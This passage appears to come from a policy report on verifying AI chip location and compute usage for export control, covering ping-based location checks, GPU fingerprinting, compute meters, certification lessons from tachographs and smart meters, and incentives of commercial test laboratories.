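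Two years earlier, IAPS had described the method mostly in theory. Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has since built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. They give no distances, signing times or error rates, so the prototype is evidence that the H100 can take part in such a check, but not of how well the chip would perform. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald expect Nvidia's own delay-based software, now part of Fleet Intelligence, to work on Blackwell chips first.

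Alpay and Alpay attribute the gap between 44 km and 270 km to the density of nearby landmarks. The quality of the GPUs did not cause it. If each vendor ran its own landmark network, a regulator could mistake a vendor with more servers for one with a better chip.

A shared network would avoid this and might not cost much. IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries, and that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Running 48 servers would therefore cost $96,000 to $312,000 a year. Mulligan reports that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 landmarks, which would cost up to $3.25 million a year to run at IAPS's rates. Avellar and Grunewald attribute a higher estimate to IAPS, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, but at the same rates even the low end would require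 about 400 servers. All of these amounts are small compared with the value of the chips.

### Identifying a chip without its key

Since a copied key completely defeats timing checks, Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. With each challenge, the server sends a new number, called a seed, which changes the race, so an evader can't simply resend an old answer.

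The test used 24 rented Nvidia H200s, each run ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as later checks. The closest registered match was the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from a pair of runs identified the right chip every time (interval 98.5% to 100%).

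Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an evader who could shorten it by 1% would save 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that overclocking or a better program could create such a margin. To limit undetected moves to 100 km, the regulator would need to know the fastest possible run time to within 1 ms, or about one part in 3,000. The regulator can't ignore the run time, because a decoy beside the landmark could forward the challenge to the real chip and return its answer, which would show only that the real chip still exists somewhere.

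They also haven't established that the fingerprints survive shipping, restarts or changes in temperature, or that an evader couldn't simulate a chip well enough to forge its answers. Accuracy measured among 24 chips may not hold among hundreds of thousands.

Alpay and Alpay propose a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. The map barely changed during six hours of heavy work on an RTX 5090, and it distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. But those are different products, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. If a chip's map stays the same, an evader could also record it once and send it again, which Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent.

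### A comparative test for several vendors

Nobody appears to have published a test that puts several vendors' location checks through the same deceptions. The conditions could look like this (the numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would choose its own):

| Condition | Settings for every vendor's chip |
|---|---|
| Distance from the landmark | Permitted sites at 50 and 200 km; forbidden sites at 400, 800 and 1,600 km |
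| Network | Quiet; congested; rerouted through a distant city |
| State of the chip | Idle; fully loaded; just restarted |
| Evader's budget and access | None; $100,000 with control of the network and the host server; $2 million with physical possession of the chips |
| Results to record | Honest replies rejected; deceptions accepted; challenges that get no reply |

A laboratory can simulate distance by adding an exact delay to a short cable instead of shipping chips around the world, though it should confirm a few results at real sites. It should use the same landmark servers for every vendor, and the vendors shouldn't operate them during the test.

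The false-accept rate is the share of deceptions that pass, and the false-reject rate is the share of honest replies that fail. Tightening the time limit lowers the false-accept rate but raises the false-reject rate, so neither rate alone is enough to compare vendors. The laboratory could set each vendor's time limit so that the same share of honest replies fails, say 1%, and then find the distance beyond which deceptions almost never pass. In the earlier example, that distance would be roughly 300 km for C and 800 km for D. A regulator can compare these figures with the distance from each permitted country to a restricted one.

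The distances will usually grow with the evader's budget, so the laboratory should report one for each budget. An evader who physically possesses the chip and can extract its key has no distance limit, so the laboratory would report the cost of extraction instead.

The test also needs attackers whom the vendor doesn't control. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan that meets this requirement. Lucid, which develops verification systems, is installing its equipment on two eight-GPU H100 servers at a government-funded research institute. The institute chooses the attacks, and Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance. They must agree on publication rules before testing begins, and the results come out even if they are bad for Lucid. One goal is to detect an unauthorised move of the GPUs.

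This account comes from the company itself and contains no results yet. Lucid plans to spend 18 months on the project and acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale such a system from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. To compare vendors, the institute would need to run the same attacks on at least one chip that isn't made by Nvidia. The target would also need to specify a distance, because detecting a move to another continent is a much weaker result than detecting a move across a border.

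### What 300 failed deceptions can show

Suppose a laboratory tries to fool a location check 300 times and never succeeds. If each independent trial had probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

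A small difference in test results may not show that one vendor's check is weaker than another's. If C's check is fooled in none of 300 trials and D's in three of 300, the difference could be chance, because two equally strong checks would produce a split that uneven about a quarter of the time. If D's were fooled six times, that probability would fall to about 3%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

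The trials must also be independent, so the laboratory should spread them over different chips, days and network routes. Repeating one deception 300 times on one chip, over one cable, in one afternoon mostly measures how steady that cable is. Even with independent trials, the 1% limit covers only the deceptions the laboratory tried. A method it missed might work every time, so the report should give the attackers' skill and budget beside the success rate.

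Whether a 1% success rate for an evader is acceptable depends on the rules for retrying. If an evader may try 100 times a day and needs to pass only once, the chance of passing on a given day is about 63%. Keeping the fastest of 20 pings creates the same problem, because the evader needs only one of the 20 to be fast enough. The laboratory should therefore count one whole check, with all the retries the regulator would allow, as a single trial.

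False rejections matter just as much. If a regulator checks 10,000 honest chips every day and 1% fail, it gets 100 false alarms a day. The unsigned proposal would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of bad readings over hours or days. If failures were independent, requiring three in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 100 days. But failures often won't be independent, because a damaged cable can delay responses from every chip in a building for a week. The laboratory would therefore have to test long disruptions as well as brief ones.

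### Idle and silent chips

A fully loaded chip may answer late, so a laboratory that measured false rejections only on idle chips would report too few. The laboratory should measure s on an idle chip, though, because an evader can keep a chip idle to make it answer as fast as possible.

An idle chip at a permitted site passes the check even if its owner is only waiting for a chance to resell it. Once the owner unplugs it, the only evidence of a problem is that it stops replying. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks can't locate chips during shipping and storage, because a chip has to be installed and connected before it can reply.

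Alpay and Alpay point out that whoever physically controls a machine can cut its power or refuse to run the test. A location check is therefore useful only if missing it has consequences, such as cancelling the key of a chip that misses its checks for a week. To set that deadline, the regulator needs to know how many chips miss checks even when their owners are honest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, an honest owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 500 stopped responding, hardware faults would be unlikely to explain it, though the owner might still have closed a building or lost a network connection.

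Vendors' chips may also differ in how often they fail to answer. If D's chips often failed to answer after a restart, the regulator would have to give D's customers a longer deadline, and an evader would have more time to move the chips. This is the reason to record unanswered challenges separately in the comparative test, instead of dropping them or counting them as rejections.

Some compliant chips will never respond to location pings because their owners keep them disconnected from the internet for security. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund argues that the Chip Security Act protects such sites by allowing periodic on-site audits instead of pings. The regulator would depend entirely on the audits at those sites.

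### Staged servers and the need for inspection

The replica servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme show how an audit alone can fail. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the three defendants included an executive and another senior employee, so inspectors can't assume that the people showing them around are uninvolved in any fraud.

Signed pings make up for this weakness of audits. Inspections can in turn catch a copied key, which answers every ping correctly, because an inspector can see that the rack holds no accelerator. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers only as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip identify itself cryptographically. They also advise inspectors to check that the people guiding visitors match names submitted in advance, to test that the equipment runs, and to look for tampered labels.

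Inspectors can test a sample of servers, as long as they choose the sample themselves. If a tenth of the servers in a large data centre are fake, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are fake, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. A smuggler who diverts a few chips from each of many sites would therefore be much harder to catch than one who empties a single building.

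Where inspectors can't travel, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Staff would need training to recognise a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number, and a signed challenge would also help them do this. For a vendor whose chips protect their keys poorly, staff would also need to examine the chip itself.

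## Testing compute meters, with lessons from tachographs and electricity meters

Location checks from different vendors all measure distance, but vendors have not yet agreed on what quantity compute meters should measure, although the law already depends on one. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can hold fractions. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

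### Three designs and how far along they are

The cheapest design adapts the performance counters already in accelerators. An Nvidia H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and power, among other things. These counters work today. Ansari considers them weak against a determined attacker, but he would use them in the near term for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate. He would keep enclosed designs for cases that need more assurance.

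The second design is Petrie's, which exists only on paper and would put thousands of licence blocks on each chip. Like a prepayment electricity meter, each block would hold a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation until it runs out. The regulator would add up the licences it had issued to get an upper limit on the chip's work, instead of reading a total from the chip. The limit would be too high for an honest owner whose chips restart often, because each restart wipes out the unused allowance.

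The third design, an enclosed guarantee processor, would sit between the accelerator and the outside world and monitor everything that passes between them. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would permanently disable the chip. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described a planned proof of concept that would use off-the-shelf parts and cost under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), gave the end of 2025 as the target for convincing prototypes. A prototype that measures power from outside the chip exists, but no public report appears to show the whole design working.

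No accelerator on sale appears to have a compute meter designed to resist tampering by its owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that if a vendor began building a guarantee processor into its chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne think outsiders could develop a version for existing accelerators sooner, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million, by replacing the component that connects the accelerator to the network. For now, a laboratory could only practise on ordinary counters, which would still be useful because all three designs raise the same question of what to count.

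### What a meter should count

A compute threshold can refer to a training run's total FLOP, a cluster's speed in FLOP per second, or another measure such as total processing performance, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

The number of bits matters because the same circuits can do more operations on shorter numbers. At full speed, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who switched from 16 to 8 bits would double the FLOP count for each hour of full use. A regulator who multiplied operations by bits would get the same total for an hour of full use in either format, because both speeds come to 15,824 trillion a second. But the regulator could not compare that total directly with the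 EU threshold, which is not weighted by bits.

Vendors and researchers also count operations differently. AI chips mostly perform multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. *Pagoda* (2025) counts each one as two FLOP, though counting it as one would also be reasonable. For Nvidia's Ampere generation, it also multiplies the number of matrix instructions by 2,048 to reflect the work each one does. Another vendor's matrix instruction may do a different amount of work, so a regulator would need a factor for every design. Published speeds may need adjusting too. One speed Nvidia advertises for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit work, assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) halves this figure before comparing chips, and notes that AMD does the same on its comparison page.

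### Two honest counters, one job

Suppose two vendors, K and L, each have a counter that works as documented. A developer trains the same model on the same data once on each vendor's chips, using 8-bit numbers. Each run needs 10^25 FLOP if a multiply-add counts as two operations.

K's chips have less memory, so they discard some intermediate results and recompute them later. This increases the FLOP they perform by half, as in an example from Scher and Thiergart where a declared 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.5 × 10^25. K's chips also pad matrices with zeros to fit their circuits, which adds 5%, and K's counter includes the padding. L's chips pad too, but L's counter leaves the padding out, counts a multiply-add as one operation and counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

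| Step | K's running total | L's running total |
|---|---|---|
| Operations the job needs | 1.00 × 10^25 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| Recomputation | 1.50 × 10^25 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| Padding | 1.575 × 10^25 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| Convention for multiply-adds | 1.575 × 10^25 | 0.50 × 10^25 |
| Weighting for 8-bit numbers | 1.575 × 10^25 | 0.25 × 10^25 |

K's meter puts the model well above the EU threshold, and L's puts it at a quarter of the threshold. If the regulator made both vendors count padding, treat a multiply-add as two operations and ignore the number format, L's total would rise to 1.05 × 10^25, assuming the same 5% padding. K's total would still be 50% higher, because its chips did more work.

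The regulator therefore has to choose whether to count all the work the chips did or only the work the job needed. Counting only the needed work better suits a threshold that stands in for a model's capability, since recomputation does not improve the model. But a meter cannot tell repeated calculations from new ones, and if the regulator deducted them on the owner's word, an evader could easily hide training by reporting it as recomputation. It would be safer to count everything and let owners claim deductions with evidence.

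### Accuracy on work with a known answer

A laboratory can test a compute meter's accuracy by running calculations that take a known number of operations. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2MNK operations on any vendor's hardware. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used this in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* to check an estimate of how busy Nvidia's chips are. The estimate is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are working, multiplied by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. For each of seven combinations of chip and number format, they ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for five minutes each.

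On the H100 with 16-bit numbers, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure in 64% of the runs, and in every run after a correction for padding. But the correction relied on profiling each multiplication separately, which a meter in the field could not do. Padding added 2–3% on average for large matrices of convenient sizes and more than 50% for some very small ones, so a laboratory would have to test both.

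Real jobs gave larger differences. Pedersen and colleagues compared their estimate with the figures that training software reported for 608 jobs at a commercial cluster. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54.27% of the chips' peak speed, while the counters indicated 25.58%. Its formula treated part of the model as handling data four times as wide as it did, which overstated the operations about threefold. With the formula corrected, the software reported 18.45%, well below the counters' figure. So a company's declaration can be far off without any intent to deceive, which is a good argument for metering.

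The same work shows that a tester needs detailed knowledge of each chip. The H100's matrix circuits run at up to 1,830 MHz on 16-bit work, while the circuits around them can reach 1,980 MHz, so using the wrong maximum would shift the result by about 8%. For the newer GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found no public figure for the matrix circuits' clock speed. They measured only Nvidia chips, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of two vendors' counters on the same job.

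### Hiding work from the meter

Accuracy tests assume an honest owner, so the laboratory also has to measure how much work an evader can do without the meter recording it. An evader could use circuits that the meter does not monitor. Pedersen and colleagues leave the H100's general-purpose circuits unmetered because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer. An evader could move some of the matrix multiplication to those circuits, but they do only 256 operations per cycle for every 4,096 the matrix circuits can do. Even with both fully busy, the meter would miss only about 6% of the chip's work. The unmetered share might be much larger on another vendor's chip.

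An owner would gain more by misstating the number format. The counter that Pedersen and colleagues use for their estimate records busy cycles but not the number format, so an owner who ran 8-bit work and declared it as 16-bit would halve the estimated FLOP count. Weighting the count by bit width would remove this gain.

Different vendors' results would be comparable if the laboratory reported the largest share of work its testers could hide at each budget, as it would report distances for a location check. An evader who can hide 30% of their work can perform about 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP while the meter shows 10^25.

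A sensor outside the chip can check what the chip is doing without relying on the vendor's counter. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply to record 23.4 hours of a GPU's current, and fitted a model to the idle periods and to inference (running a trained AI model). The method flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows in which the GPU was training, even when training was disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes in which training was hidden by alternating it with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

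The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a regulator would need a stricter rule for acting on them. If the operator secretly trained a model while the baseline was being recorded, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of trouble, so an independent tester should make the recording. The method detects a kind of work but does not count operations. Converting power into FLOP requires each chip's energy efficiency, which varies by vendor. Baker and colleagues add that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas measuring individual chips could mean fitting a device between each chip and its power supply.

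### Storing totals and joining them up

A laboratory could test whether an owner can reset the total by cutting a chip's power at random moments, reinstalling old firmware and restoring saved data, then checking that the signed total never falls. It should also check what happens when the chip cannot report, because if the meter stops counting when it loses its connection, an owner could hide use by disconnecting it.

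Frontier training uses thousands of chips, so a metering system also has to combine their totals without counting any operation twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried a single running total, the first chip would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, which gives the correct total of 3,000. They estimate that the log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this log a "receipt". It travels with the data so that an auditor can trace a finished model back to its random starting point.

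A developer could still stop before the threshold and bring the partly trained model back as outside data, which would restart the compute count from zero. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to inspect outside data or else impose a long delay before the chips accept it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months. In a cluster with two vendors' chips, each vendor's chips would also have to read the other's receipts, and testing each chip alone would not show whether they could.

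### The EU digital tachograph

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem with tachographs, which record a lorry's speed and distance and its driver's hours of work and rest. EU law limits how long drivers can work, so a driver or haulage company can earn more by falsifying the record. The EU has required digital tachographs in new heavy vehicles since 2006.

Under the EU's 2014 tachograph regulation, a maker needs a functional certificate, a security certificate and an interoperability certificate before it can get a model approved for sale. The functional tests check that the device records correctly. A single laboratory under the European Commission's authority runs the interoperability tests, which check that one maker's equipment works with another's. The technical rules set security protection profiles for the main components, including the unit in the cab, the motion sensor and the driver's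 card. These profiles require EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 added, so the laboratory has to assume a highly capable attacker. An accelerator meter would need the same three kinds of evidence, and rival tachograph makers have shown that they can meet the same demanding profile.

Certification did not end tachograph cheating. Some cheaters left the certified electronics alone and disturbed the motion sensor from outside, so that a genuine unit recorded a moving lorry as stationary. In 2009, the EU responded by requiring new units to check the sensor's readings against an independent source of motion data. Police and inspectors still find manipulated tachographs, but these finds don't show how common manipulation is, because officers tend to stop vehicles they suspect. A compute meter could fail in the same way if an evader left its key and counter intact but falsified the signals that reach the counter.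 A profile for meters should therefore require a second source of data from the start, perhaps the chip's power draw.

The 2014 regulation also added satellite positioning and let officers read warning signs, such as conflicting motion data, from passing vehicles by radio. Ordinary civilian satellite signals carry no proof of origin, so a false transmitter could imitate them. Units in vehicles first registered since August 2023 have had to support signed messages from the EU's Galileo satellites. Galileo's signing service was not yet fully operational then, so the Commission had to allow transitional units. A regulator could have the same trouble if it certified chips before the landmark servers or the service collecting meter readings were ready. A signed message also proves only who sent it, since somebody could relay a genuine signal to a receiver elsewhere.

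Inspection is the hardest part of the tachograph system to copy. Approved workshops must check tachographs at least every two years, and officers can stop any lorry on an EU road. A regulator could similarly send inspectors to cloud companies in its own country, but it would have no equivalent of the roadside check for smuggled accelerators.

### Germany's smart-meter gateway

A smart-meter gateway collects readings from a building's electricity meter, then signs, encrypts and sends them to authorised companies. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote a protection profile for it that also combines EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. Separate measurement law covers the accuracy of the readings, and the national metrology institute gives the approval. A similar division would suit compute metering, because checking a FLOP count and judging how hard a key is to extract probably require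 different experts.

The profile's assumptions about attackers transfer less well to compute meters. It assumes that the gateway sits on private premises with basic physical protection, and that an on-site attacker has less motive than a network attacker because a local attack reaches only one gateway. An evader with 10,000 accelerators on private premises has far more to gain from local attacks.

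A 2016 law made the rollout mandatory only after the BSI found that at least three independent makers offered certified systems. The current main version of the profile dates from 2014, but the first gateway was not certified until December 2018. The third was certified in December 2019, and the BSI issued its finding in February 2020. Waiting for three makers kept the first from gaining a captive market, but it also made the mandatory rollout wait for the third maker's certification.

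In March 2021, the Higher Administrative Court for North Rhine-Westphalia suspended the BSI's finding in an interim ruling, after a challenge from a company that sold other metering systems. The court held that the gateways did not meet the law's interoperability requirements and were not certified as meeting them. It did not object to their security certificates. The BSI had relied on an annex to its technical guideline that, according to the court, fell short of the statutory minimum and had not gone through the required committee hearing. Parliament amended the law later that year, and a 2023 law dropped the condition of three makers.

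A rule that waits for several vendors gives an agency a reason to settle for what they can all deliver, whether or not that happened in this case. With accelerators, the wait could also be much longer, because Nvidia dominates the market and its rivals could delay the rule by not applying for certificates. A fixed deadline, after which no vendor could export uncertified chips, would remove that incentive. The deadline would have to allow for the industry's pace, since several generations of accelerators could be released and replaced in the nearly six years between the German profile and the BSI's finding.

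## Commercial test laboratories: cost, incentives and record

A deadline for certified accelerators would give a lot of power to the laboratories that test them. Under Common Criteria these laboratories are private companies, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains, and much of what they judge is evidence the vendor has prepared.

### Accreditation, payment and review

A laboratory needs accreditation before it can do this work. Assessors from a national accreditation body check its staff, methods, equipment and records against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and return periodically. In the United States, a NIST programme accredits both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 laboratories. Certification schemes can add their own conditions. Under EUCC, for example, a laboratory that evaluates products for the "high" level also needs authorisation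 from its country's cybersecurity certification authority.

Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory can do the work, but the vendor chooses the laboratory, negotiates the price and pays the bill. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to manage threats to their impartiality but allows them to take payment from clients, since most commercial testing depends on it.

The certification body reads the laboratory's reports, asks questions and may send someone to watch tests, but it doesn't normally repeat the attacks. It can therefore spot a badly justified score much more easily than notice that nobody tried a particular attack. NIST has taken some discretion away from FIPS laboratories by having its own server issue the test cases for cryptographic algorithms and check the answers. A search for unknown weaknesses has no known correct answers, so a server couldn't check it this way.

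Outsiders see less of an evaluation than the certification body does. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) report in *sec-certs* that laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential, so nobody else can repeat the evaluation. As a result, the laboratory that first evaluated a product usually does the later re-evaluations too.

### Price, duration and the pace of new chips

Public figures for the price of a Common Criteria evaluation are rough. Janovsky and colleagues say one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years, but they don't give separate figures for each assurance level. A $500,000 evaluation would add $5 to the price of each chip if the vendor sold 100,000 of them, and $250 if it sold 2,000. Both amounts are small for a $30,000 accelerator, though the difference favours the largest vendor.

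Time is a bigger problem. In late November 2026, NIST's list of modules under review had 181 entries. atsec's list dates certificates 5445 and 5461 eight days apart in the summer of 2026, which suggests the programme was issuing about two a day. At that rate it would clear the list in about three months. This estimate rests on eight days shortly before the September deadline for moving to FIPS 140-3, when the pace may have been unusual. It also leaves out the time a module spends at the laboratory before NIST sees it.

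The H100's validation took far longer to arrive. Nvidia began shipping the chip in 2022 and was already selling a newer generation when it got the certificate. The gap was nearly four years, but Nvidia may have applied late, so the wait in the queue may have been shorter. Even so, Nvidia has said it intends to release a new generation every year, and an 18-month evaluation would finish after the next chip had gone on sale.

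A vendor willing to give the laboratory early samples and unfinished designs could start the evaluation before release. It would also have a strong reason to want a quick answer. If it sold 10,000 accelerators a month at $30,000 each, a month's delay would hold up $300 million of sales, hundreds of times the laboratory's fee. Such a vendor would care much more about a laboratory's speed, and how many awkward questions it asks, than about its fee.

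### How a vendor could game the evaluation

The simplest way for a vendor to get an easier evaluation is to shop for a lenient laboratory. Many countries recognise one another's certificates, so it can often look abroad too. It can ask several laboratories how long the work would take and which attacks they would try, and choose accordingly, without requesting leniency. A regulator would know only about the laboratory the vendor hired.

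Vendors can also prepare for a test they know in advance. The security-component profile described earlier has a public companion document that sets out the evaluators' activities. The Dedicated Security Components iTC credits two test laboratories, atsec and DNV GL, with helping to write the profile. Publishing the tests lets honest vendors see what they have to achieve, but it also lets a vendor concentrate on the listed attacks and neglect others. For a location check, a vendor could select its steadiest chips for the laboratory or supply firmware tuned to the test conditions. The regulator could make this harder by buying chips on the open market and keeping some test conditions secret until the laboratory has the samples.

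Repeat business puts subtler pressure on a laboratory. A laboratory that knows a vendor's design can evaluate the next generation faster, so the vendor has good reason to return. But if the laboratory finds a flaw in the new chip that the old one also had, it has to tell the vendor and the certification body that it missed the flaw last time. There are also very few accelerator vendors, so a laboratory that specialised in their chips might depend on one client for much of its income.

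Some evidence from other industries suggests that who pays an assessor can affect its findings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), whose experiment on pollution auditors is discussed below, cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. For security laboratories, the argument rests mostly on incentives. Janovsky and colleagues say that payment by vendors encourages laboratories to certify products that should fail, but the cases they examine don't show that any laboratory knowingly did so.

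### Flaws that evaluators missed

Those cases show that competent evaluators can miss serious flaws. The closest equivalents to an accelerator's root of trust are trusted platform modules (TPMs), which hold a computer's keys and attest to its software. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) found that the time two of these modules took to sign a message varied slightly with secret values. By timing enough signatures, an attacker could work out the signing key without opening the device.

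One was an STMicroelectronics chip certified at EAL4 with additions, whose protection profile explicitly required protection against timing attacks. The other was Intel's firmware module, which runs on a small processor inside Intel's chipsets.

| Module | Attacker's position | Signatures needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics chip | Full control of the computer | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
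| Intel firmware | Full control of the computer | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware | Ordinary user of the computer | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware | Remote user of a private network server | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

Moghimi and colleagues also saw signing times vary in a TPM made by Infineon, a large maker of security chips, but found no way to recover a key from the variation. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on a different Infineon product, a secure chip used in the YubiKey 5 series of login keys and in many other devices. An attacker who has the device can extract its secret signing key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and can then clone the device. The flaw had gone undetected through many high-level Common Criteria evaluations of Infineon chips.

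Those evaluations were not fully independent of one another, because the products shared Infineon's cryptographic code and composite evaluation gives later laboratories little reason to re-examine something the first one overlooked. The ROCA flaw, also in Infineon's shared code, spread through certified products in the same way. A vendor that used one certified root of trust in several generations of GPU would run the same risk.

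Evaluators can also miss a mistake in how a product uses a certified part. Janovsky and colleagues describe Minerva, a timing flaw reported in 2019 in a smartcard certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2. The card relied on a certified cryptographic toolbox with a secure set of functions and a fast set. According to the toolbox's security target, the fast set had no protection against certain attacks. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. The toolbox's certificate was accurate, but the laboratory evaluating the card should have checked that the developers followed the certificate's conditions.

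### Whether certification still helps

Supporters of certification can reply that breaking a certified chip still takes a lot of work, which is largely true of EUCLEAK. The attacker needs the device, measuring equipment and specialist skill. The security consultancy NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to duplicate the attack, which Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, called "particularly crafty" work. If EUCLEAK scored 31 points or more, even certificates at the highest vulnerability grade could have been correct under the rules, although few buyers of login keys would have understood that the certificates allowed for such an attack. An evader would have to repeat the extraction on every chip, so a flaw of this kind in an accelerator might be tolerable if each extraction took enough work.

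The reply fails for TPM-FAIL. The attack was easiest for someone with full control of the computer, which an owner already has. The 80 minutes are machine time, and software could attack every module at once, so attacking 10,000 would take little longer than attacking one. A comparable flaw in an accelerator would bring v in the evader's cost model close to zero, regardless of the chip's certified resistance to physical attacks.

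Another reply, which has only limited support, is that products without certificates do worse. Moghimi and colleagues mention research that found more severe flaws in hardware security modules, the appliances that companies use to guard important keys, and say that no outside authority has tested most of them. The attack on the certified STMicroelectronics chip also needed 32 times as many signatures as the attack on Intel's firmware. But that compares only two products, and the certified chip still failed completely.

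The sec-certs project, which has the most data, used software to match 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates to the US government's database of publicly reported flaws by vendor, product name and version. It found at least one flaw for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7% in all. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the product matches were right. The true share of certificates with flaws is probably higher than 7%, because the matching was cautious and many flaws never reach the database. About 59% of the flaws became public after the product's certification date, and the rest were already public, though some of the products may have contained fixes.

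Products that were evaluated more strictly tended to have less severe flaws. Janovsky and colleagues used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The average severity of a product's flaws had a correlation of −0.34 with its vulnerability-analysis grade and −0.28 with its overall assurance level. The number of flaws was almost unrelated to either, with correlations of −0.08 and −0.02. A regulator might find the link with severity somewhat reassuring, since one severe flaw in a root of trust matters more than ten trivial ones.

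Evaluation may not have caused the improvement, because products certified at higher levels may be simpler or their makers more careful. The analysis also left out smartcards, the category closest to a root of trust, because the database lists so few of their flaws. The study found only two, ROCA and an earlier attack on Google's Titan login key, affecting 23 certificates. Every product in the study had a certificate, so the results can't show how certified products compare with uncertified ones.

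### The Gujarat audit experiment

If the main problem is that vendors choose and pay their examiners, a regulator could have someone else choose and pay them. The best test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

The audit system had safeguards much like those for security laboratories. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the measurements alone for a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so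 many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants in 2009 and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
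- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within 10 days of the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

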